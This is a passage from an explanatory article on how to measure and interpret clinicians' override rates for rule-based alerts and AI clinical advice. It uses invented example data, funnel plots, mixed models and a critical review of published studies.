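Removing the alerts for this combination would halve the number of interruptions. But doctors overrode the other alerts 84% of the time, so the hospital's override rate would fall by only four percentage points. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how much the alerts burden doctors.

### What recorded reasons are worth

Many systems prompt clinicians to give a reason for each override. Poly and colleagues found that the most common reasons were that the clinician would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

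Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked whether doctors did what they had promised. They took 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts from US primary care practices and compared the stated reasons with the patients' records. In 121 of the overrides that the researchers considered appropriate, the prescriber had selected "will monitor as recommended", but the records showed monitoring in only 43 (35.5%). Prescribers who said they would adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so others may keep their promises more often. (One table in the review by Poly and colleagues gives this study's override rate as 53.4%. The study itself reports 60.2%, and 53.4% is the share of the sampled overrides that came from the ten most common pairs of drug classes.)

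A missing reason is also weak evidence of carelessness, because the prescriber may still have had one. Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of the 80 cases in which prescribers chose "other" and explained nothing. In the two Saudi hospitals, clinicians recorded no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and 68% of the reasons they typed in made no sense.

Recorded reasons are more useful for finding faulty alerts. When doctors at the Belgian hospital overrode the blood-thinner alert, they usually gave the reason that the patient was not taking the two drugs together. The pharmacists' reviews supported this, and Van De Sijpe and colleagues recommended a separate search period for each pair of drugs.

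### Rates for AI advice in live use

Researchers seldom publish override rates for AI systems. Waldock, Guni and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, reviewed 50 studies, of which only four reported override rates, ranging from 12% to 38%. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2026), a review of trials of both rule-based and AI systems, found that clinicians followed between 17% and 74% of the advice in the five studies that reported how often they did so.

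The largest set of figures comes from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), which followed 461,818 women at 12 breast cancer screening sites in Germany. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and each could choose whether to use the AI. In 44% of examinations, neither did. Counting this non-use as an override would be misleading because the radiologists never saw the AI's advice.

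When radiologists did use the AI, they first read the mammograms without seeing its assessment of suspicious areas. If a radiologist found nothing suspicious but the AI had rated the examination highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again. The AI gave this rating to 3,959 examinations in the AI group. The alert appeared in 2,233 of them, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077 and rejected it in 1,156. The override rate was therefore 52% of the alerts that appeared.

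The alert was designed to appear only if the radiologist had found nothing suspicious. It did not appear in 1,726 of the 3,959 examinations, presumably because she had already reached the same conclusion as the AI. Dividing by all 3,959 and counting every examination without an acceptance as an override would give 73%, but this would count agreement as rejection. An acceptance sent the case to a meeting of radiologists and was not the final decision. Only 541 of the 1,077 acceptances led to the woman being recalled for more tests.

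The AI also labelled some examinations "normal". Radiologists sent 5.2% of these to the same kind of meeting, and 5.1% in the comparison group, where the software hid the labels. The apparent override rate of 5.2% is therefore probably little more than the rate at which radiologists disagree with the AI without seeing its label. The two groups may have differed in other ways, though, since radiologists chose when to use the AI.

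Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a study of 15 clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it. A language model checked clinicians' notes during each visit and gave a green, yellow or red rating. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could leave their decision unchanged. If they changed it, the model checked the notes again. The clinics tracked the share of visits that were "left in red", meaning the model's last rating in at least one category was red.

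The software recorded the ratings for the comparison group without showing them to the clinicians. At the start of the study, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so the alerts seemed to have little effect. Later, the rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not. The 40% is how often visits end in red without alerts, not an override rate, because these clinicians had no advice to reject. A hospital needs this figure to judge whether its own rate reflects a response to the advice.

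The choice of total also affects how large the improvement looks. Clinicians who saw the alerts made fewer of the mistakes that caused them, and the share of their visits that started with a red rating fell from 45% to 35%. If nearly all the visits left in red had also started in red, the share of these visits that clinicians left unresolved fell from about eight in ten to just under six in ten. This is proportionally a smaller improvement than the fall from 35–40% to 20% of all visits.

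### A fall from 87.64% to 33.29%

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method reduced clinicians' override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%, although no clinician in the study accepted or rejected any advice.

The researchers used 6,689 records of patients with cardiovascular disease who had stayed at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. A language model produced a diagnosis for each record and rated its own confidence and the clarity of its explanation. A formula then gave the diagnosis a score:

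score = *w*₁ × confidence + *w*₂ × similarity + *w*₃ × length

Similarity measures how close the AI's diagnosis is to the one in the patient's record. Diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters get full marks for length, and all others get 0.7. The weights and the pass mark depend on the clarity rating. The program recorded an override whenever a score fell below the pass mark.

The 87.64% came from earlier settings of this system, and the rate fell as the researchers adjusted them. Changing the pass mark alone can lower the rate. A diagnosis with a score of 0.60 counts as an override if the pass mark is 0.65, but as an acceptance if the pass mark is 0.55.

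Yu and colleagues also report that overrides fell to 1.7% when the AI was highly confident, and interpret this as support for the idea that well-calibrated confidence scores increase clinicians' trust. But the formula itself rewards confidence. For diagnoses with the highest clarity rating, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the pass mark is 0.55. A diagnosis with full confidence, the minimum similarity of 0.1 and the lower length score gets 0.5 + 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.67. It passes even though it barely resembles the doctors' diagnosis. (The paper gives the count behind the 1.7% as 390 of 2,298, which would be 17%. The totals elsewhere in the paper leave room for only 40 overrides in this group, so the percentage appears to be right and the count wrong.)

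The fall therefore shows that the program accepts more of the AI's diagnoses under the final settings than under the earlier ones, not that clinicians would accept them. A hospital also could not use the formula as it stands for a new patient, because it requires the diagnosis that doctors record by discharge. Yu and colleagues plan to compare the program's overrides with physicians'.

### Why the rate changes when the advice does not

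Changing a threshold can also lower the override rate of real clinicians. Suppose a system produces 100 alerts, and clinicians override 36 of the 40 weakest and 24 of the other 60, for a rate of 60%. If the hospital hides the 40 weakest alerts, the rate falls to 40%, even though the AI and the clinicians' responses to the remaining alerts haven't changed. The Nairobi clinics set a more lenient threshold during testing because their system produced too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories.

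How the hospital introduces the system matters too. Early in the Nairobi study, the software was slow, so advice often arrived too late to be useful, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. The clinics made the software faster, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit and showed them how their "left in red" rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell after these changes, but the study can't show how much each one contributed.

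Hospitals can also make alerts harder to override, but the override rate may still be high. Doctors at the Belgian hospital overrode 88.2% of alerts even though they had to type a reason and enter a password each time. Requiring a reason may instead lead clinicians to choose another option. In the kidney disease study, doctors had to justify an override but not a delay, and Samal and colleagues suggest that some may have clicked "remind me next visit" to avoid giving a reason.

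*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reports that an extra confirmation step raised acceptance of AI advice by 23%, but the psychologists in the study were simulated. The program chose each response at random according to set probabilities. If it chose an override whose probability was below a "friction" setting, it changed the override to an acceptance. A higher setting could therefore only increase acceptance, so the result is not evidence of how real psychologists would react.

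Alert fatigue can raise the override rate over time. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* quotes the researcher van der Sijs, who defines it as a mental state in which alerts take so much time and energy that clinicians wrongly override important ones along with irrelevant ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a UK study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode them more often than those who received fewer than ten. But the busier nurses' alerts may also have been less relevant, and the study relied partly on the nurses' own reports.

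A high override rate alone is not evidence of fatigue. The perfect prescriber in the earlier example overrode 83% of alerts without missing a dangerous prescription. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) also distinguishes overrides from fatigue and lists other reasons for an override, including a duplicate message, a known exception and a justified clinical decision. The evidence for fatigue would be stronger if clinicians overrode the same kind of alert, for similar patients, more often as the total number of alerts rose.

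Fear of a lawsuit could push the rate in the opposite direction. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on experiments in which mock jurors considered malpractice cases against radiologists. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. When the AI had flagged the bleeding, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In another, a radiologist missed a fatal lung cancer, and 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it. In both cases, a smaller share of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the problem.

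A radiologist who knows this may order another scan instead of overriding a warning she believes is false. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, is concerned about this kind of defensive medicine, which would lower the override rate without making the warnings more accurate. But the experiments tested jurors, not radiologists, so they don't show how much the fear of being sued changes clinical decisions. The pressure may also depend on what a court hears about the AI, because fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew how often the system made mistakes.

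## How overrides are distributed across clinicians, cases and time

Clinicians in the invented data set overrode the AI in 20.5% of their decisions. That rate could come from ten clinicians who each reject about one recommendation in five, or from a very different group.

| | Each of five frequent overriders | Each of five infrequent overriders | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
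| Overrides | 30 | 11 | 205 |
| Initial disagreements | 30 | 30 | 300 |
| Rejected the AI's answer in a disagreement | 29 | 10 | 195 |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 1 | 20 | 105 |

None of the ten clinicians has an override rate near 20.5%. The first five hardly ever change their minds when they disagree with the AI, while the other five switch in two out of three disagreements, so nobody is near the pooled switch fraction of 35% either. Advice to trust the AI more might help the first group and harm the second.

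### Plots by clinician

A histogram of override rates shows how many clinicians fall in each band of rates. With bands of ten percentage points, five clinicians fall between 10% and 20% and five between 30% and 40%. The band from 20% to 30%, which contains the average, is empty. With bands of 50 points, all ten clinicians would fall in the same band, and the histogram would not show the two groups.

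A dot plot avoids this problem and suits small groups better. It shows each clinician as one dot, ordered by override rate, with a line for the 95% confidence interval and the number of cases beside it. The interval runs from roughly 21% to 39% for a clinician who overrides 30 in 100 cases, and from roughly 5% to 17% for one who overrides 11 in 100. These intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

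Real clinicians can differ even more. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 389 radiologists at a US health system that introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. When the AI flagged a clot, radiologists agreed 84% of the time. Even after five years of use, some rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them.

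Chance can explain part of such a range. Radiologists in the study read only five to ten of these scans a month on average, and the AI flags only some of them. A radiologist who tends to reject 16% of flagged clots has about a 9% chance of rejecting none out of 14.

Radiologists in the same bar of a histogram of override rates may also have reached that rate in different ways. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often radiologists moved the mouse over the AI's alerts. Radiologists who did this for about 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of flagged clots, and so did those who did it for about 45%. Those in between agreed with 91%. The researchers suggest that the 8% group bypassed the alerts and the 45% group checked them closely.

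### Plots by case

A plot by case has one bar or dot for each case, showing how many clinicians overrode the AI on it. It works best when several clinicians judge the same cases. Suppose the ten clinicians all read the same 100 scans. Their 205 overrides could be spread evenly, with about two on each scan. At the other extreme, they could all fall on 30 scans, with all ten clinicians overriding the AI on 11 of them and only the five frequent overriders doing so on the other 19.

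If each clinician's overrides fell on scans at random, about nine of the 100 scans would have no overrides. If 70 had none, that would be strong evidence that something about the scans affects whether clinicians override the AI. The hospital should then examine the 11 scans that everyone overrode, because the AI may have a fault that clinicians can see. If the overrides are spread thinly across the scans, the clinicians' habits more likely explain them. A researcher can also sort the cases by the AI's stated confidence.

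When the advice is a treatment plan, the plot can show how far each override departed from it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with critical care physicians, arranged the possible treatments on a grid and classed each choice as one the AI had mentioned, one next to it on the grid, or any other. This classification separates small adjustments from complete rejections.

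### Funnel plots

Clinicians rarely have equal numbers of cases, and those with few cases are more likely to have extreme override rates by chance. A funnel plot allows for this. *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling* (Hirsch, Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues, 2018) lists its four parts. The vertical axis shows the indicator, here the override rate, and the horizontal axis shows a measure of precision, such as the number of cases. A horizontal line marks the target, usually the average, and control limits mark how far a clinician's rate could plausibly stray from the target by chance.

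For a proportion, the limits are

*p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the target, *n* is the clinician's number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% limits and 3.09 for 99.8% limits. The limits get closer together as *n* grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape. (Anyone copying the formula from Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, should note that the version printed for the control limits leaves *p*(1 − *p*) outside the square root. In this example, that would make the limits about two and a half times too narrow.)

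With a target of 20.5% and 100 cases, the standard deviation is about 4 percentage points. The 95% limits are 12.6% and 28.4%, and the 99.8% limits are 8% and 33%. Rates of 11% and 30% are each 9.5 points, or about 2.35 standard deviations, from the target, so all ten clinicians fall outside the 95% limits but inside the 99.8% limits. If chance were the only cause, about one clinician in 20 would fall outside the 95% limits on average.

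The same gap between a clinician's override rate and the target is more unusual when the clinician has more cases. An override rate of 30% would be 1.2 standard deviations from the target for a clinician with 25 cases, but 4.7 for one with 400.

The choice of total also affects the funnel plot. If the plot uses only initial disagreements, the target becomes 65% and each clinician has 30 cases. The two groups' rates are then 97% and 33%, about 3.6 standard deviations from the target, so all ten clinicians fall outside even the 99.8% limits. They looked less unusual in the first plot because it included 70 cases per clinician in which almost nobody had a reason to override.

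Data are overdispersed when far more clinicians fall outside the limits than chance would produce. Hirsch and colleagues found overdispersion in 152,583 prescriptions from 56 neurology and psychiatry practices in Germany. They plotted how often each practice prescribed drugs that a national scheme rated as a last choice. About a quarter of the practices were above the upper limit, and this hardly changed after adjusting for the patients' age, sex, illness and number of medicines. When they widened the limits to allow for overdispersion, only three practices remained outside. A separate statistical model identified two of those three.

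Widening the limits can remove the finding a researcher is looking for. In the invented data, a common correction multiplies the standard deviation by 2.35, because the typical clinician is 2.35 standard deviations from the target. Every clinician is then exactly one standard deviation away, so the plot has no outliers. The correction treats the split between the two groups as background variation.

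*Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* therefore recommends statistical correction only as a last resort, after a search for missing explanations. A clinician inside the limits is also not necessarily average. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, found signs of systematic differences in mortality among units within the limits.

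### Separating real variation from chance

Observed override rates vary partly because clinicians differ and partly by chance. Subtracting the variance expected from chance from the observed variance gives an estimate of the real variance between clinicians. In the invented data, every clinician's rate is 9.5 percentage points from the average, so the observed variance is about 90. The variance expected from chance is 21 for a rate of 30 in 100 and 9.8 for a rate of 11 in 100, an average of about 15. This leaves an estimated real variance of about 75, or a standard deviation of 8.7 points.

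Real differences between clinicians also mean that decisions by the same clinician resemble each other, which statisticians call clustering. The intracluster correlation measures this as the share of total variance that lies between clinicians. A yes-or-no decision with a 20.5% chance of an override has a total variance of 1,630 squared percentage points, of which 75 lies between clinicians, so the correlation is 75/1,630, or about 0.046.

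That looks negligible, but its effect grows with the number of decisions per clinician. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of a pooled rate:

design effect = 1 + (decisions per clinician − 1) × intracluster correlation

The design effect here is 1 + 99 × 0.046, or about 5.6. The 1,000 decisions therefore carry as much information about the average clinician as 180 independent ones, and the margin of error around 20.5% grows from 2.5 points to 5.9. To learn more about clinicians in general, a researcher should recruit more clinicians instead of giving more cases to the same ten.

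The correlation can be much higher. In *Bridging the experience gap*, 48 anaesthesiologists each answered 20 scenarios, some with the help of a language model. The correlation in accuracy between answers from the same doctor was 0.40, so the design effect is about 8.7 and the 960 answers are equivalent to roughly 110 independent ones for comparing groups of doctors. Clustering reduces precision less when each clinician works both with and without the AI, because each person's results are then compared with their own.

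Decisions also cluster by case, since a blurred scan may trouble everyone who reads it. A mixed model can handle both kinds of clustering at once:

log-odds of an override = average + clinician effect + case effect

The model treats clinician effects and case effects as random draws from two distributions and estimates the spread of each. Statisticians call the effects crossed when several clinicians judge the same cases. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations for clinical AI advice, tested its model of participants' accuracy and found that it needed both effects.

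Small studies may not be able to estimate both clinician and case effects. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), which is not a clinical study, 124 people made 372 decisions about 60 news articles. The estimated effect of the articles on whether people switched to the AI's answer was zero, but with only about six decisions per article, this is weak evidence that the articles made no difference.

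### Shrinkage and small denominators

A mixed model can also estimate each clinician's own rate. It pulls the observed rate towards the average, and pulls harder when the clinician has few cases. This is called shrinkage. In its simplest form,

estimate = average + (observed rate − average) × real variance / (real variance + chance variance)

For a clinician with 30 overrides in 100 cases, the last factor is 75/(75 + 21) = 0.78, and the estimate is 27.9%. For a clinician with three overrides in ten cases, the chance variance is 210, the factor falls to 0.26, and the estimate is 23%. Both clinicians have an observed rate of 30%, but the second estimate is lower because ten cases are weak evidence that a clinician is unusual.

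Shrinkage usually assumes that clinicians' rates form a single bell-shaped curve around the average. The invented data contain two separate groups, so the method pulls everyone towards a rate that nobody has. The simple formula also fails for a clinician with no overrides in ten cases, because the estimated chance variance is then zero and the formula treats the 0% rate as exact.

The problem of small numbers is worst for relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), because both leave out most of a clinician's cases. Each invented clinician has 30 initial disagreements, and the AI is right in only about 17 or 18 of them. If a clinician's true RAIR is 40%, the observed value could easily be anywhere from 17% to 63%. Narrowing that range to 35% to 45% would require about 370 disagreements in which the AI was right, which would take more than 2,000 cases.

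The 223 dermatologists described earlier had far fewer, with an average of about six cases each that counted towards RAIR and two or three that counted towards RSR. A dermatologist with only two cases that count towards RSR can only have an RSR of 0%, 50% or 100%. The averages across all the dermatologists are much more reliable than a ranking of individuals would be.

Dividing clinicians by seniority doesn't always solve the problem. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 50 of 76 initial disagreements (66%), compared with 157 of 187 (84%) for senior residents. Professors rejected it only 26 times. Their final diagnosis was right in 11 of these cases (42%), with a margin of error of about 19 points even before allowing for clustering.

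### Why clinicians need similar cases

Two clinicians who use the AI in the same way can have very different override rates if one sees more difficult cases. Suppose both override the AI on 10% of routine scans and 50% of difficult ones. If 10% of one clinician's scans are difficult and 50% of the other's are, their overall override rates will be 14% and 30%.

The usual remedy is to compare each clinician's overrides with the number expected for the same mix of cases. Over 100 scans, the first clinician would be expected to make 14 overrides and the second 30. Both match their expected number, so each has a ratio of actual to expected overrides of 1. This comparison only works if the records capture what makes a case difficult. Randomly assigning cases is better because it also balances unrecorded differences, although small samples can still differ by chance.

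*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* shows how the mix of cases and doctors can affect comparisons of override rates. It covers 102,887 alerts from rule-based software in a hospital emergency department. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least severely ill. Internal medicine doctors overrode 61% of alerts, compared with 64% for emergency doctors. That gap disappeared after adjustment for differences in patients, alerts and the doctors' rank, but senior faculty still overrode fewer alerts than residents.

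Clinicians who see identical cases can still disagree with the AI at different rates. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, physicians saw the same patient information but prescribed widely different doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs before they saw the AI's advice. How widely their doses varied also seemed to depend on the patient. An AI dose may therefore match one physician's plan and contradict another's. Over 100 cases, a clinician who disagrees with the AI 10 times and overrides it every time has an override rate of 10%. One who disagrees 30 times and overrides it in only half of those cases has a higher rate, 15%.

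### How AI affected 140 radiologists differently

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined whether AI helps some clinicians more than others, which override rates alone don't show. (This is a different team from the one whose program cut an override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%.) The study covered 140 radiologists, 324 patients and 15 kinds of finding on chest X-rays. The radiologists gave each finding a probability from 0 to 100, and the reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

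The researchers used two designs. In one, 107 radiologists each read 30 cases with the AI's probabilities and 30 different cases without them. In the other, 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases both ways, with two weeks between sessions. The AI's effect on a radiologist was her average error without it minus her average error with it, so a positive number means improvement. The researchers shrank the individual effects towards the average and allowed for clustering by patient and radiologist.

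Across all findings, the AI's effects on radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. Radiologists' average errors without the AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the AI could change how a radiologist compared with her colleagues.

One piece of the evidence for this variation is weaker than it looks. The researchers split 136 of the radiologists at the median effect and found a highly significant difference between the halves, which had average effects of 0.47 and −0.36. But the half chosen for larger effects must have a larger average, and splitting 136 random numbers the same way would give a similarly tiny p-value. The spread that remains after subtracting the part expected from chance is better evidence.

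Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited. When the researchers used all three to separate clinicians expected to benefit more from those expected to benefit less, the two groups had almost the same average effect (0.07 and 0.09). But the margins of error were about 0.3 either way, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

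The AI's accuracy on the case mattered more. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference standard, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, their errors rose by 17 points. A hospital might therefore gain more from finding the cases where its AI fails than from choosing which radiologists use it.

### Regression to the mean

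The weakest radiologists appeared to gain most from the AI when Yu and colleagues used all the cases to calculate both a radiologist's unaided error and the effect of the AI. Each extra point of unaided error went with an extra 0.36 points of improvement.

This pattern was largely an artefact of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad or good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A radiologist who has an unlucky set of unaided readings will probably do better next time even if the AI is useless, but the improvement is counted as an effect of the AI. Her bad luck raises both her unaided error and the measured effect, because the effect is calculated partly from unaided error.

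If the AI has no effect on anyone, the slope that appears by accident is

false slope = noise variance / (true variance + noise variance)

where the true variance is the real spread in radiologists' unaided error. With a true variance of 4 and a noise variance of 2, the slope is 2/6, or 0.33.

Yu and colleagues solved the problem by split sampling. For each unaided case in turn, they used a radiologist's result on that case to measure the effect of the AI, and her results on all the other unaided cases to measure her unaided error. Bad luck on one case therefore no longer affected both measurements. The slope was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

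The benefit diagrams described earlier have the same weakness when the same unaided judgements are used to calculate both the horizontal-axis values and the change in accuracy. Hospitals can make a similar mistake with override rates. If ten clinicians each have a true override rate of 20.5% and see 100 cases a month, the highest observed rate in a month will average about 27%. If the hospital sends that clinician for training, her rate will probably fall to about 20% the next month, even if the training has no effect.

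### Changes over time

A run chart plots the override rate for successive weeks or months, with a horizontal line at the median. A long series of points on one side of the line suggests a real change. If nothing has changed, the chance that eight particular points in a row all fall on the same side is 1 in 128.

Each point on a chart of weekly override rates needs enough cases. If the ten invented clinicians each judge ten cases a week, their combined rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so a move from 17% to 24% could easily be chance. A chart for one frequent overrider would be almost useless, because the standard deviation would be about 14 percentage points.

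The override rate on a combined chart can also change because different clinicians are working. If the frequent overriders handle 80 of 100 cases one week and 20 of 100 the next, the rate will fall from 26.2% to 14.8% even though no one's behaviour has changed. A separate line for each group would show this.

Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, analysed 2.7 million medication alerts that rule-based software sent to 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul. They left out doctors who were not active throughout the 18-month study, which reduced the effect of staff turnover on the results. Doctors overrode 61.9% of alerts overall, and the override rate began to rise more steeply after about 12 months.

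On average, doctors' override rates were 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12. But the changes had a standard deviation of 8.3 points, and for a quarter of the doctors, the rate rose by less than 1.5 points or fell. Chance explains little of this variation for a doctor with the median of 37.5 alerts a week, because it would produce a standard deviation of only about 2 points if the alerts were independent. Doctors who received more alerts had larger increases, which fits alert fatigue. But the software also produced more alerts after the first year, so the kinds of alert may have changed.

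The radiologists studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues moved in the opposite direction, rejecting 30% of the AI's flagged clots in the first year and 12% by the second. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right or begun to defer to them too readily, and a run chart looks the same in either case. The hospitals introduced the AI at different times and its interface improved during the study, so changes in the sites and the software may also have contributed.

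Behaviour can change within a working day. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of a decision-support system based on several language models. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two emergency units, one with the system and one without. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks.

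The odds that a doctor would open the system also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 42% chance an hour later and about a 7% chance after eight hours.

Yesil attributes the decline in use from week to week to tiredness during shifts, but hours on shift can't explain that decline unless shifts became longer. The novelty may have worn off instead. Tiredness is also only one possible cause of the decline within a shift, since doctors may have fewer new decisions to make near the end. Researchers could test the tiredness explanation by comparing doctors who treated similar patients at the same time of day but had started their shifts at different hours.

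These figures measure non-use rather than overrides, but non-use can affect the override rate. The odds that doctors used the system were about three times as high for radiology consultations. If tired doctors open the system only for their hardest questions, its override rate could rise late in a shift even if they are just as willing to follow its advice.

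## Judging whether an override was right

A clinician who overrides the AI far more often than her colleagues may be correcting its mistakes or adding her own. To find out, a researcher has to compare each override with the reference standard. In yes-or-no decisions, an override either replaces a wrong answer with a right one or does the reverse.

### Final accuracy and the break-even point

If clinicians accepted all of the AI's advice, their accuracy would equal the AI's. Each right override adds one correct decision to that total, and each wrong override takes one away, so

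final accuracy = AI accuracy + (right overrides − wrong overrides) / all decisions

With the 95 right and 110 wrong overrides in the invented data set, this gives 80% − 15/1,000 = 78.5%.

Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right, however accurate the AI is. The clinicians were right in 95 of 205 overrides, or 46%, so they fell just short of this break-even point. But they did much better than chance. The AI was wrong in 20% of cases, so random overrides would have been right only 20% of the time, and 205 of them would have cut accuracy to 67.7%. The clinicians could often recognise the AI's errors, but not often enough to improve on it. (Reliance loss and discrimination loss, by contrast, measure how far they fell short of the best possible choices.)

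In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) applied both comparisons to judges' bail decisions. 90% of the judges did worse when they overrode an algorithm than the algorithm would have done, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked.

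With more than two possible answers, a clinician can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. If 30 of the 205 overrides did this, the break-even share would fall to 43%.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) takes a more favourable view of overrides, arguing that each one records an expert's preference and that developers could train clinical AI on these preferences much as they train chatbots on human ratings. But a preference can be wrong. Of the 205 overrides in the example, 110 would train the AI to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The paper also describes the later outcomes as observable, but hospitals often never learn what the right answer was.

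### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

The 50% break-even point holds only if all errors are equally serious. Suppose a missed disease is *c* times as harmful as a false alarm. If the AI calls a case clear and the clinician calls it diseased, a right override prevents a miss and a wrong one causes a false alarm. Such overrides are worthwhile if the share that are right exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). If the clinician instead rejects the AI's finding of disease, a right override prevents a false alarm and a wrong one causes a miss, so the share must exceed *c*/(1 + *c*). If a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the two break-even points are 20% and 80%.

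The 205 overrides might divide as follows, with the net benefit measured in false alarms.

| Override | Right | Wrong | Share right | Break-even | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "clear" to "diseased" | 60 | 60 | 50% | 20% | 60 × 4 − 60 = 180 |
| From "diseased" to "clear" | 35 | 50 | 41% | 80% | 35 − 50 × 4 = −165 |
| Both together | 95 | 110 | 46% | – | 15 |

The overrides lower accuracy but slightly reduce the total harm from errors, because they prevent 60 misses and cause 50. Total harm falls whenever a miss is more than 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. The hospital would do better still if clinicians kept adding diagnoses the AI missed but stopped dismissing the ones it made.

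### Overrides that nobody checks

These calculations assume that the hospital knows the correct diagnosis in every case. In practice, a patient may have a biopsy if the clinician suspects cancer, but goes home without one if the clinician sees nothing wrong. This is called selective verification, because only some patients get the definitive test and the clinician's decision affects which ones.

Suppose the hospital tests all 120 patients whose clinicians changed "clear" to "diseased" and none of the other 85, and finds that 60 of the 120 overrides were right. The share of all overrides that were right could then be anywhere from 29% (60/205), if every unchecked override was wrong, to 71% (145/205), if every one was right. The overrides could therefore have changed accuracy by anywhere from −8.5 to +8.5 percentage points.

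These bounds are wide, but they require no guesses about the untested patients. Reporting only the 120 known cases would give 50%, which is higher than the true 46% because the unchecked overrides were right less often. The hospital's figures would also omit the most serious errors in the example, the 50 diseases that clinicians wrongly dismissed.

Selective verification is common in research on diagnostic AI. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing*, a review of tests for thyroid nodules, identifies it as the most frequent source of bias. Studies generally had a tissue diagnosis only for nodules that surgeons had removed, and left out those that doctors were monitoring, which were probably more often benign. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) report a similar problem in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. Only seven of the 13 studies they reviewed checked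 a cancer registry for women whose screening result was negative. The other six counted only cancers that screening had found, so they could miss a cancer that a radiologist had wrongly dismissed.

Researchers can narrow the bounds by testing a random sample of the unchecked cases. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study nurses in Uganda who screened schoolchildren for rheumatic heart disease with handheld ultrasound. All 522 children who screened positive had a full heart scan, as did 3,301 of the 10,658 who screened negative.

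Among the children with a full scan and no other heart condition, 122 had the disease, and the nurses had detected 98 of them, or 80%. But each child in the sample who had screened negative represented about three such children. Scaling up the 24 missed cases gives roughly 77 among all the children who screened negative, which lowers the detection rate to about 56%. The researchers' correction, which also adjusted for age, sex and weight, gave 60%.

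The hospital in the example could test a random 34 of its 85 unchecked patients. If 14 of those overrides were right, it would estimate that 46% of all 205 overrides were right, with a 95% range of roughly 41% to 52%. When the test is too invasive for people who seem healthy, hospitals may have to use follow-up or a registry instead.

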